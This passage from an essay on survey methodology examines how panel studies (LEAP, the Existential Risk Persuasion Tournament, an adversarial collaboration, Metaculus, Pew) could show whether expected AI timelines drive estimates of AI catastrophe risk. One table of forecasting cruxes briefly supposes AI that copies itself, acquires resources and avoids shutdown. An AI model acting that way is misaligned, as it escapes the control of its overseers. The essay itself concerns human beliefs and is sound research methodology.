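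Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the survey had asked about the panel's future votes, and the institute corrected both the report and the post. The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose Yara sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid". Otherwise she expects an ambiguous situation in which 20% would choose it:

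> Expected share of votes for "rapid" = 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%

If the institute replaced the question with a simple one about the probability of rapid progress, Yara would answer 10%, a drop of 17 points, although she hadn't changed her mind. Someone who had misread the original question as asking for a probability would give the same answer to both versions. As with a change of answer format, these uneven shifts would appear in the RI-CLPM as real changes in belief.

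Keeping the old wording would avoid most of this, though some members may have followed the dispute and now read the question differently. It would be safest to ask both the old and new questions in the same wave. Researchers could then continue the original series, start a better one, and see how each person's two answers relate. The AGI question in wave 8 has a similar weakness because it also asks what other panellists will agree on. A respondent who expects AGI in 2035 could answer 2040 because she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it has arrived.

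### Uncertainty is not change

Murphy and colleagues also report that "within-forecaster uncertainty" accounts for 49% of the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts, and disagreement between forecasters for the other 51%. This split is different from the one the RI-CLPM estimates between within-person change and between-person differences, though the two are easy to confuse.

On many questions, experts give three numbers: a central forecast, a low one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three numbers, combine the curves and divide the total variance:

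> Total variance = average variance of each person's own curve + variance between the centres of the curves

The first part, the 49%, describes how unsure people are when they answer, so it would exist even if LEAP had surveyed everyone only once. Suppose Zane forecasts that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a low estimate of 9% and a high estimate of 28%. If he gives the same three numbers every year, he is always uncertain, but his within-person change is zero. Someone else could give a very narrow range each year but move it a long way between surveys.

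The 51% includes both lasting differences between experts and anything that affected their answers on that one occasion. Separating the two requires asking the same experts the same question again, so an analyst planning a panel can't use the 51% as an estimate of how much of the variation is stable.

### What a third or fifth answer would add

By wave 10, in July 2026, researchers could use LEAP's data to study how one belief had changed between two occasions. They couldn't fit even the ordinary CLPM for timelines and risk, because that model needs two answers about each. The institute planned from the start to repeat earlier questions in the panel's second year, which began in mid-2026, and to continue the surveys for at least three years.

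Asking the same people about AI's impact a third time would let researchers start to separate settled views from revisions that fade. In the earlier example of a single belief, where the true stable share was 60%, an ordinary sampling error in a panel of 100 people could move the estimate to 20%. If all 264 matched members answered again, the same calculation would put a typical estimate between about 43% and 69%. That range is still wide, but it would be enough to reject the idea that these beliefs have no stable part.

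To study inference, LEAP would have to repeat the AGI question from wave 8 and the catastrophe question from wave 9, preferably in the same survey. It would also need to ask for an overall probability of catastrophe, since the published wave 9 forecasts are all conditional on either slow or rapid progress. Repeating the questions in spring 2027 and spring 2028 would give three answers about AGI dates, counting wave 8. Repeating them every six months from spring 2027 would give five by autumn 2028, although the first gap would be twice as long as the others.

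The number of participants would limit what LEAP could detect with three answers per person. At least two thirds of the experts and superforecasters from wave 1 also completed wave 8, a good rate for a demanding survey. If the group of 264 shrank by a tenth at each further repetition, about 214 people would have given three answers and 192 would have given four. With Cao's example values, the panel would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.25 with three answers, or 0.18 with four. If answers vary as much as in the earlier examples, an effect of 0.25 means that the risk estimate rises by roughly one point after someone gives a date five years earlier than usual. LEAP could therefore detect a strong habit of inferring danger from short timelines, but would probably miss a weak one.

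A fifth answer would improve the precision a little more, but it would mainly help researchers compare quiet periods with eventful ones, to distinguish inference from differences in how strongly people react to news. LEAP is unusually well suited to this because its members also make many short-term forecasts. If a new system scores 33% on a test, someone who predicted 14% will be more surprised than someone who predicted 30%, so researchers could estimate how much each development surprised each person. They would have to account for other ways in which people who make low forecasts may differ.

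Outside researchers may not be able to do any of this. The institute publishes group results and runs a website where readers can explore the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues list next steps that include ways to display members' written explanations while protecting their privacy, but they don't mention releasing individual forecasts that others could link across waves.

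## What can forecasting tournaments and structured debates add?

LEAP's members answer questionnaires. Three years before LEAP began, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which people made forecasts, argued about them and then forecast again. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes would lead to a catastrophe or to human extinction. Sources differ on how many of them were experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the tournament's full report gives 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The full report is probably right, because its breakdown of the experts by field (32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate) adds up to 80.

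### Four forecasts in four months

Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interview one of the organisers, who describes four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other and revised again.
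4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

This looks like a four-wave panel, one wave more than the RI-CLPM needs. Everybody answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, but participants only had to answer a random selection of 45 other questions, which seem to have included those about when advanced AI would arrive. Fewer than 169 people therefore repeatedly gave both a date and a risk estimate. According to a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, which would leave about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. Even if all 111 had answered both questions at every stage, Cao's example values imply that a cross-lagged effect would have to be about 0.23 or larger for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

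Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Despite this, few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Morris writes, in a post about the institute's next steps, that people disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, such as this one.

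People can only revise their risk estimates in response to their timelines if their timelines change. If four months of argument changed neither belief, the tournament provides little evidence about whether a change in timelines would have changed risk estimates, and it doesn't show that a disposition was holding everyone's beliefs in place. Some participants may also have stopped reconsidering their answers. One commented that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. Someone who gave the same forecast at stages 3 and 4 could have weighed the other side's arguments and rejected them, or never read them.

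*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to check a forecast for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. These results fit the idea that people's dispositions affect their forecasts most where feedback is weakest, although the strongest believers may instead have had different information about long-run risks.

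The tournament's best evidence for a disposition is that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A short AI timeline gives little reason to expect nuclear war, so a broader outlook probably explains at least part of this pattern. Karger suggests in the interview that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. Some people might also give high numbers to anything unlikely, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups, because experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates (about 0.004%) for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids.

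### Why debate is a problem for the model

In an ordinary panel, the researchers try not to influence what people think between waves, but the XPT's organisers gave participants new people to argue with at each stage. Suppose Anton, a superforecaster, expects human-level AI in 2080 and puts the risk of extinction at 0.5%. At stage 3, an expert on his new team persuades him that progress is faster than he thought, and he moves his date to 2060. At stage 4, he reads another team's argument that AI will be hard to control, and raises his risk estimate to 1.5%. These were separate arguments, but in an RI-CLPM his answers would count as evidence that an earlier date leads to a higher risk estimate.

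Holding the lagged effects equal across stages is also hard to justify, because talking to people who agree with you is very different from talking to people who don't. Teammates also influence one another, so 111 participants provide less information than 111 people who never met. If the debate works as intended, it changes people's usual level of belief, which the model assumes is fixed.

The debate's big advantage over a questionnaire is that participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. If Anton had written that AI in 2060 left too little time for safety research, this would be direct evidence that he was reasoning from his timeline, although people don't always explain their own beliefs accurately. An analyst could look for such explanations among the few people who changed both forecasts.

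### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the 172 presumably counts each date in a question separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

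Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use these results to decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. They also don't show that beliefs about AI progress and AI risk are unrelated, because the accuracy scores include questions about hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Someone who foresaw rapid AI progress could have lost that advantage by being too optimistic about green technology, as many forecasters were. A better test would use only the AI questions, to see whether people who in 2022 expected faster progress also gave higher risk estimates. This would still be a correlation between people, but now that the answers are known, the institute could also ask the same people for new risk estimates and see whether those most surprised by AI progress had become more worried.

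### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together a smaller group for an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

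Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

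Here an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 were:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the debate may not be the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments or the public to AI. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Slower research would normally mean a later date for advanced AI, so this is close to the inference that the method is meant to detect. But regulation could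 also have made AI seem safer without changing the date. Panels should therefore also ask what regulation people expect, since questions about dates and risk alone would miss this.

The remaining gap probably doesn't come from the two groups misunderstanding each other. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched what the other group had written. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. These look like differences in disposition, but the study can't show whether they came before people's views on AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*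 suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, whatever their personality. Asking both groups how they judge arguments on unrelated subjects would help settle this.

### Which timeline?

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future: the median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

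A survey that asked only the first question would suggest that timelines have nothing to do with the disagreement about risk, while one that asked only the second would suggest that they explain nearly all of it. The second question is less useful than it looks, because a world in which AI has replaced humans as the main force is already close to what many people fear. The answers are also linked by arithmetic, since anyone who expects AI to become that powerful in 2450 has to give a low probability of it destroying humanity by 2100, even if they think it will be very dangerous when it arrives. When the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. A panel should therefore also ask about risk over a longer period, or about how dangerous advanced AI would be whenever it arrived.

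Choosing people from the two extremes also exaggerates the correlation between beliefs. Suppose that dates and risk estimates are unrelated within each group, but the groups' averages are two standard deviations apart on both. The correlation across all 22 people would still be 0.5. An RI-CLPM would attribute most of this to the random intercepts, and an analyst could mistake the effect of how the organisers chose participants for a strong disposition. The model also needs more than 22 people, and more waves than the two in which they gave their main risk estimate, at the beginning and the end.

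### What people say would change their minds

The project is more useful for its conditional forecasts, in which people say what their risk estimate would become if a particular event happened. Participants gave the estimates for "yes", and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated those for "no". These are the medians for five of the questions:

| Event | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
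|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 26% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Testers find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030 | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
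| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030 | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

The first question is the closest to a timeline question, because growth that fast would probably require very capable AI. Both groups would be more worried if it happened, much as LEAP's experts saw more danger in rapid progress. But one concerned participant would become less worried, because a year of such growth would mean humanity had survived the arrival of very capable AI. An average lagged effect would hide this kind of difference between participants.

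Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense if they trust their peers to have noticed something important. In a panel study, a change of opinion among a few respected researchers is therefore another kind of news that could move both beliefs at different speeds.

Knowing the answer to one of the best cruxes, the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The other 95% doesn't necessarily come from dispositions, because other events by 2030 might matter more, participants didn't say how they would respond to several events together, and much of the relevant evidence may come after 2030. Sceptics' low starting probabilities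 also limit how far they can expect to move. Somebody at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later being at 1%, because a 10% chance already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Do they then change their minds?

In a conditional forecast, people predict what they would believe if an event occurred. Comparing that prediction with the observed revision to their estimate after the event is another way to check whether they follow their own reasoning, as suggested earlier for LEAP.

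The comparison works even if the event doesn't happen, because today's estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances:

> Estimate now = chance of event × estimate if it happens + chance of no event × estimate if it doesn't

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20%, gives an event a 35% chance and would raise her estimate to 28% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%. For sceptics, the predicted change when an event doesn't happen is usually far too small to measure. A sceptic who starts at 0.1%, gives an event a 1% chance and would rise to 1% if it happened should fall to 0.09% if it doesn't.

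One person's revision is weak evidence, because an event can also alarm people who had no particular plan to respond to it. Suppose three people make conditional forecasts and the event then happens:

| Person | Estimate before | Forecast if the event happens | After, if people do as they said | After, if everyone rises by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | 2% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Bea | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
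| Carlos | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Carlos's answer is the same in both cases, so only a comparison across people can distinguish them. It would test whether those who predicted the largest changes changed the most. This also avoids the RI-CLPM's problem of opposite reactions cancelling out, since each person has said in advance which way they would move.

A mismatch would still need careful interpretation. Most participants seem to have answered the conditional questions by imagining what else would probably be true if the event happened. A sceptic asked about AI avoiding shutdown may have pictured a serious incident, and could reasonably keep her estimate at 0.1% if the finding came from a contrived laboratory test. Other news would also arrive between the forecast and the event, so researchers should ask the conditional question again as late as possible.

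A match between predicted and actual revisions isn't conclusive either, because people who remember their forecasts may follow them to appear consistent. Researchers could check for this form of panel conditioning by reminding a random half of participants of their forecasts. Someone prone to worry may also predict large upward revisions and then make them. The comparison can show that people revise their beliefs as they said they would, but not why they came to reason that way.

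Morris describes a plan to ask XPT participants to update their long-run forecasts after learning the answers to short-run questions, such as how much developers had spent on the largest AI experiment. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030, when its participants could be asked to update in the same way. With only 22 participants, this test could detect a strong tendency to follow the conditional forecasts they had stated, but detecting a weak one would require many more people.

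### Forecast histories on Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast thousands of questions and can revise their answers until a question closes. Some of its questions about when general AI will arrive have been open for years, and others concern catastrophes caused by AI. A researcher with each user's dated forecasts would have far more than four answers from some people, though these would be given without organised debate.

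The useful number is how many users have repeatedly updated their forecasts on both a timeline question and a risk question. The total number of forecasters on each question doesn't show this, because it includes people who forecast only once. Two questions might have a thousand forecasters each, but only fifty people who revised their forecasts on both at least twice. Metaculus's public graphs show only the combined forecast, so outsiders would need Metaculus to provide each user's forecast history, linked across questions.

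The risk questions also need checking. One is how likely it is that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. A respondent could raise that probability just because they had become less worried about nuclear war.

Irregular timing is a more serious problem. Suppose a new AI system leads Dora, one evening in February, to move her date from 2040 to 2035 and her risk estimate from 10% to 15%. She enters the new date immediately but doesn't open the risk question until May. A researcher who records the latest forecasts at the end of March and the end of June would find that her date changed before her risk estimate. If timeline questions attract more attention than risk questions, many users could show the same false delay.

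Continuous-time models allow for unequal gaps between answers, but they don't solve this. They would treat Dora's old 10% as her real belief in March unless the researcher discarded it. Using only newly entered forecasts creates a different bias, because people are more likely to visit a question when something has changed their minds. People who saw the same news and didn't change their minds would be missing. Users also choose which questions to answer, and those who keep returning to questions about AI catastrophe are probably unusually interested in it.

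Metaculus could avoid much of this by inviting a random group of its users to answer both questions on the same day every three months. Their earlier forecasts would show what they believed before the panel began.

### Forecasters who explain their updates

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes dated updates by named forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and by that November it was around 2030. These updates usually give reasons, so readers can see whether a forecast changed because of new evidence, a correction to a model or a different definition of the milestone. A panel survey that recorded only the two dates would not show which of these explained the change.

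But there are very few of these forecasters, and they work together. If one of them finds a mistake in a model they share, several dates may move at once. They also tend to publish when they have something new to say, which causes the same timing problem as on Metaculus. An update about dates might not include a new estimate of the risk. Even with a hundred updates from three people, the RI-CLPM would have only three people's usual levels from which to estimate the correlation between random intercepts.

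A researcher could instead model each forecaster's answers over time separately. Each forecaster would have to report both beliefs at regular intervals, and twenty quarterly updates would take almost five years to collect. Until then, the forecasters' written reasons are more useful than their numbers. If forecasters often say that a later date leaves more time to make AI safe, a larger panel could ask its members how much extra time they think a delay would provide and how much it would reduce the risk.

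## What do repeated surveys of the public and of AI users offer?

In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults about AI in a single week, about ten times the number of experts in LEAP. They belong to its American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 people who answer surveys on many subjects. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew picks households at random from a list of US postal addresses, so nobody can volunteer for the panel. Pew sends out one or two surveys a month, and many go to only about half of the members.

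This is a panel survey, but Pew normally publishes percentages for the whole group, which show no more than a repeated cross-section would. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how many Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The total was the same in 2023 and 2026, but different age groups moved in opposite directions:

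| Age | More concerned, 2023 | More concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% |
| **All adults** | **52%** | **52%** |

People also moved between age groups during those three years, but that would explain only about 2 points of the 12-point drop in concern among those aged 50 to 64.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) contains a similar case. The share of adults with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI rose slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 62% to 67%. Over the same period, during which the presidency changed parties, the share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

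Even these breakdowns don't show which individuals changed their answers. To find that out, an analyst has to link each person's answers across surveys. Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) explains that every respondent has an identifier for this purpose. Most of Pew's weights, which make a sample match the population, are for single surveys, so the analyst would need new weights to use the linked answers to describe Americans in general.

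The number of people with linked answers falls quickly as surveys are added. If each survey drew a random half of an unchanging panel of 10,000, about 2,500 people would answer any two given surveys, 1,250 any three and 625 any four. The true numbers will differ, since some surveys invite more members than others and people leave the panel. But gaps in people's records do less harm here than in most panels, because when Pew decides at random whom to leave out of a survey, the missing answers are unrelated to what those people believe, and maximum likelihood estimation can use the answers they gave at other times.

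### Which questions has Pew repeated?

In *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for nine AI concepts in four Pew surveys between November 2021 and August 2024. Only two appeared in three surveys: whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI, and how much they have heard about it. The other seven appeared in two. They concluded that there was too little overlap for a formal model of change over time.

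Their check covered only four surveys, and Pew asked some of the same questions in others. Adding the surveys listed by Pew Research Center (2025) and those from 2026 gives a longer record:

| Question | Times asked | When |
|---|---|---|
| More excited or more concerned about AI | 6 | Nov 2021, Dec 2022, Jul–Aug 2023, Aug 2024, Jun 2025, Jun 2026 |
| How much people have heard about AI | 5 | Dec 2022, May 2023, Jul–Aug 2023, Aug 2024, Jun 2025 |
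| How often they interact with AI | 4 | Dec 2022, Feb 2024, Aug 2024, Jun 2025 |
| Whether they will ever trust AI with important decisions | 2 | Aug 2024, Jun 2025 |
| Whether AI will lead to fewer jobs | 2 | 2024, Jun 2026 |

The June 2026 survey also covered a subject from 2022, whether AI in medicine will be good or bad for patients. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults had become more pessimistic about this.

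The first two questions in the table appeared together in four surveys, about 8, 12 and 10 months apart, so an analyst could try an RI-CLPM to see whether people become more worried after hearing more about AI, or pay more attention after becoming worried. Field's survey of experts did not resolve a similar question. With 625 people and Cao's example values, the RI-CLPM would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.10.

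The number of people surveyed suits the basic model better than their answers do. Both questions offer only three options, while the model assumes a continuous scale. The 2021 survey also asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence", so its answers about concern aren't fully comparable with those from later surveys.

Scoring the answer options in the wrong order can also distort results. Rafe and Das report average scores on the concern question of 2.27 in 2021, 2.31 in 2022 and 2.27 in 2024, which suggests no change. Over the same period, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 51%. The averages match Pew's percentages if "more excited" counts as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally concerned and excited" as 3, the order in which the options appear in the questionnaire. A person who moves from mixed feelings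 to concern then drops from 3 to 2. If mixed feelings count as 2 and concern as 3, the average rises from 2.19 in 2021 to 2.40 in 2024.

### Concern is not an estimate of catastrophe

None of the repeated questions asks about a catastrophe, or about when human-level AI will arrive. The closest question in the June 2025 survey asked people to rate the risks of AI for society as a whole, and 57% rated them high or very high. Pew then asked about half of those people for their main reason:

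| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes information less accurate | 18% |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 17% |
| People will use it for bad purposes | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |

Only 9% specifically mentioned AI taking over, or about 5% of all adults. Someone could therefore become much more concerned about AI without changing her estimate of extinction risk. For example, she might have lost work to a chatbot or found that her children no longer write their own essays.

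Questions about speed have a similar problem. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but this is a judgement about how fast it should advance and doesn't show when they expect human-level AI. An enthusiast who expects it in 2028 could be happy with a pace that someone who expects it in 2070 considers too fast.

Another poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 American adults in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war. The question shows how people rank the dangers, but it would be a poor measure of belief for a panel, because a respondent who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still choose AI.

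### Cross-lagged studies of trust and chatbot use

Researchers have started to use cross-lagged models to study how people feel about AI and how they use it. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed employees in various American industries three times and fitted a cross-lagged panel model to three kinds of trust in AI. Calculative trust comes from weighing AI's benefits against its drawbacks, cognitive trust from judging it competent, and affective trust from feeling comfortable with it. In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, they report that calculative trust led to cognitive trust, which led to affective trust. They also report effects in the reverse direction, from affective to cognitive trust and from cognitive to calculative trust.

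Stable differences between people could produce this pattern even if no kind of trust influenced another. Suppose that 60% of the variation in each kind is stable, and that the stable levels correlate at 0.8 between neighbours in the chain and at 0.64 between its two ends. Suppose also that the remaining variation is unrelated between kinds and between waves. The CLPM would then give false effects of 0.21 in both directions between neighbours, but only 0.11 between calculative and affective trust. In a sample of moderate size, the larger effects could easily be statistically significant and the smaller ones not, which would look like trust developing in stages.

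Fitting an RI-CLPM would be the obvious check, but it doesn't always work. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a study with three waves about eight weeks apart. The researchers fitted the RI-CLPM to all their variables and then to the main ones only, but neither version produced stable estimates. They suggest that people's answers changed too little between waves, and that three waves provided too little information to estimate so many parameters. They therefore kept the CLPM and describe its results as predictions, not as effects within a person. It is unknown whether those results would have held if stable differences between people had been removed.

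*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 people who used an AI system over several sessions. A full RI-CLPM would have needed a larger sample, so the study used lagged regressions that subtracted each person's average from their scores. Such regressions are biased when there are few waves. The study also tested 20 effects among five aspects of people's relationship with the AI, so about one would be significant by chance even if none were real.

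The choice of questions can change which variable appears to predict the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used social chatbots more became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Differences in how precisely people answered could explain why the results differed. A panel on AI risk could have the same problem if it relied on one question about worry.

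Several other studies survey the same people more than once but can't test effects in both directions. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults three times about their motives for using AI, but asked about problematic use only the last time. *Beyond Overlap* used people's sense of identity with AI to predict how threatened they later felt by it, without controlling for how threatened they had felt earlier. Its sample question about threat concerned losing one's job.

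*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily AI use at a German institute rose from 52% to 96% over three survey waves. But the waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and people joined and left in between, so the rise may partly reflect changes in who answered.

None of these studies measures beliefs about AI timelines or catastrophe, and there seems to be no published study that fits a CLPM or an RI-CLPM to such beliefs. Findings about trust or use may not apply to them. People who use a chatbot every day learn how good its answers are, so their trust can follow their experience. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. Inference could matter more for such an estimate, because reasoning is one of the few things that can change it. Disposition could also matter more, because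 experience can't correct the estimate.

The best evidence of a lasting outlook behind the public's attitudes to AI comes from Europe. In *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six countries three times. Their model separates differences between people from changes within them, but has no cross-lagged effects. People with consistently higher political trust, especially in the European Union, were much more positive about AI. Trust in institutions may plausibly also affect risk estimates, since someone who trusts governments may expect them to keep AI under control. But it gives people little reason to expect human-level AI to arrive earlier or later, so it may not explain why timelines and risk estimates are correlated.

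### Two answers at a Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed members of the public at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asking the same people about existential risk before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

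Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people moving up, 6 moving down and 54 giving the same answer. If people had simply switched answers at random, such an uneven split would be very unlikely. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
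|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. A rise from 59% to 61% therefore counted as 20 points. But this rounding can't explain the whole rise. To produce the reported average, the 29 people who moved up must have risen by a mean of at least 21 points. Moving to a neighbouring range adds at most 20, so some of them must have moved up by two ranges or more.

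The study can't show whether anyone's belief changed for longer than the evening, because the two answers were little more than an hour apart. Someone who was still worried a month later would have given the same answers as someone who had returned to her old view by the next morning.

The study had no comparison group either. Because the gap between surveys was short, other news about AI is unlikely to have changed many minds during the talk. But people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll, or revised their first answer because the survey had made them think about the question. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Kestin and Soares could have learned more by sending the questions again a month later and by surveying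 people who had wanted to come but couldn't get in.

The biggest gap for studying inference is that the survey had no question about when people expected human-level AI. The talk might have changed both their expected dates and their risk estimates, or only their risk estimates. The survey did measure how confident people were, and those whose risk estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). But both changes happened between the same two surveys, so the data can't show which came first.

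The differences by familiarity are still useful for planning a panel. If people who already know the arguments rarely change their views, a panel of experts will provide few changes from which to estimate a lagged effect. A panel of newcomers will provide more, but many of them may still be forming a settled view, which the RI-CLPM handles badly.

### Many members of the public or a few experts?

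Large public samples can detect smaller effects, but only if people answer carefully enough, and the public's estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Suppose that the true effect of soonness on risk is 0.15 in every group, and that careless answers shrink it by different amounts. With four waves and Cao's example values:

| Panel | Effect left after careless answers | Power |
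|---|---|---|
| 250 experts | 0.15 | 78% |
| 1,000 members of the public | 0.075 | 78% |
| 3,000 members of the public | 0.0375 | 66% |

If careless answers remove three quarters of the effect, a sample twelve times as large has slightly less power than the smaller sample would have without careless answers. A larger sample also makes a false effect caused by careless answers more likely to be statistically significant.

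A large sample lets researchers look for groups of people whose beliefs fit together in different ways. Rafe and Das found five such groups using eight questions that 4,788 members of Pew's panel answered in August 2024. In three of them, people's views on whether to regulate AI were closely linked to their confidence in governments and companies to do it well, but in one of the two largest groups they were not. If people also differ in how they connect timelines with danger, an average lagged effect for the whole public could describe very few people.

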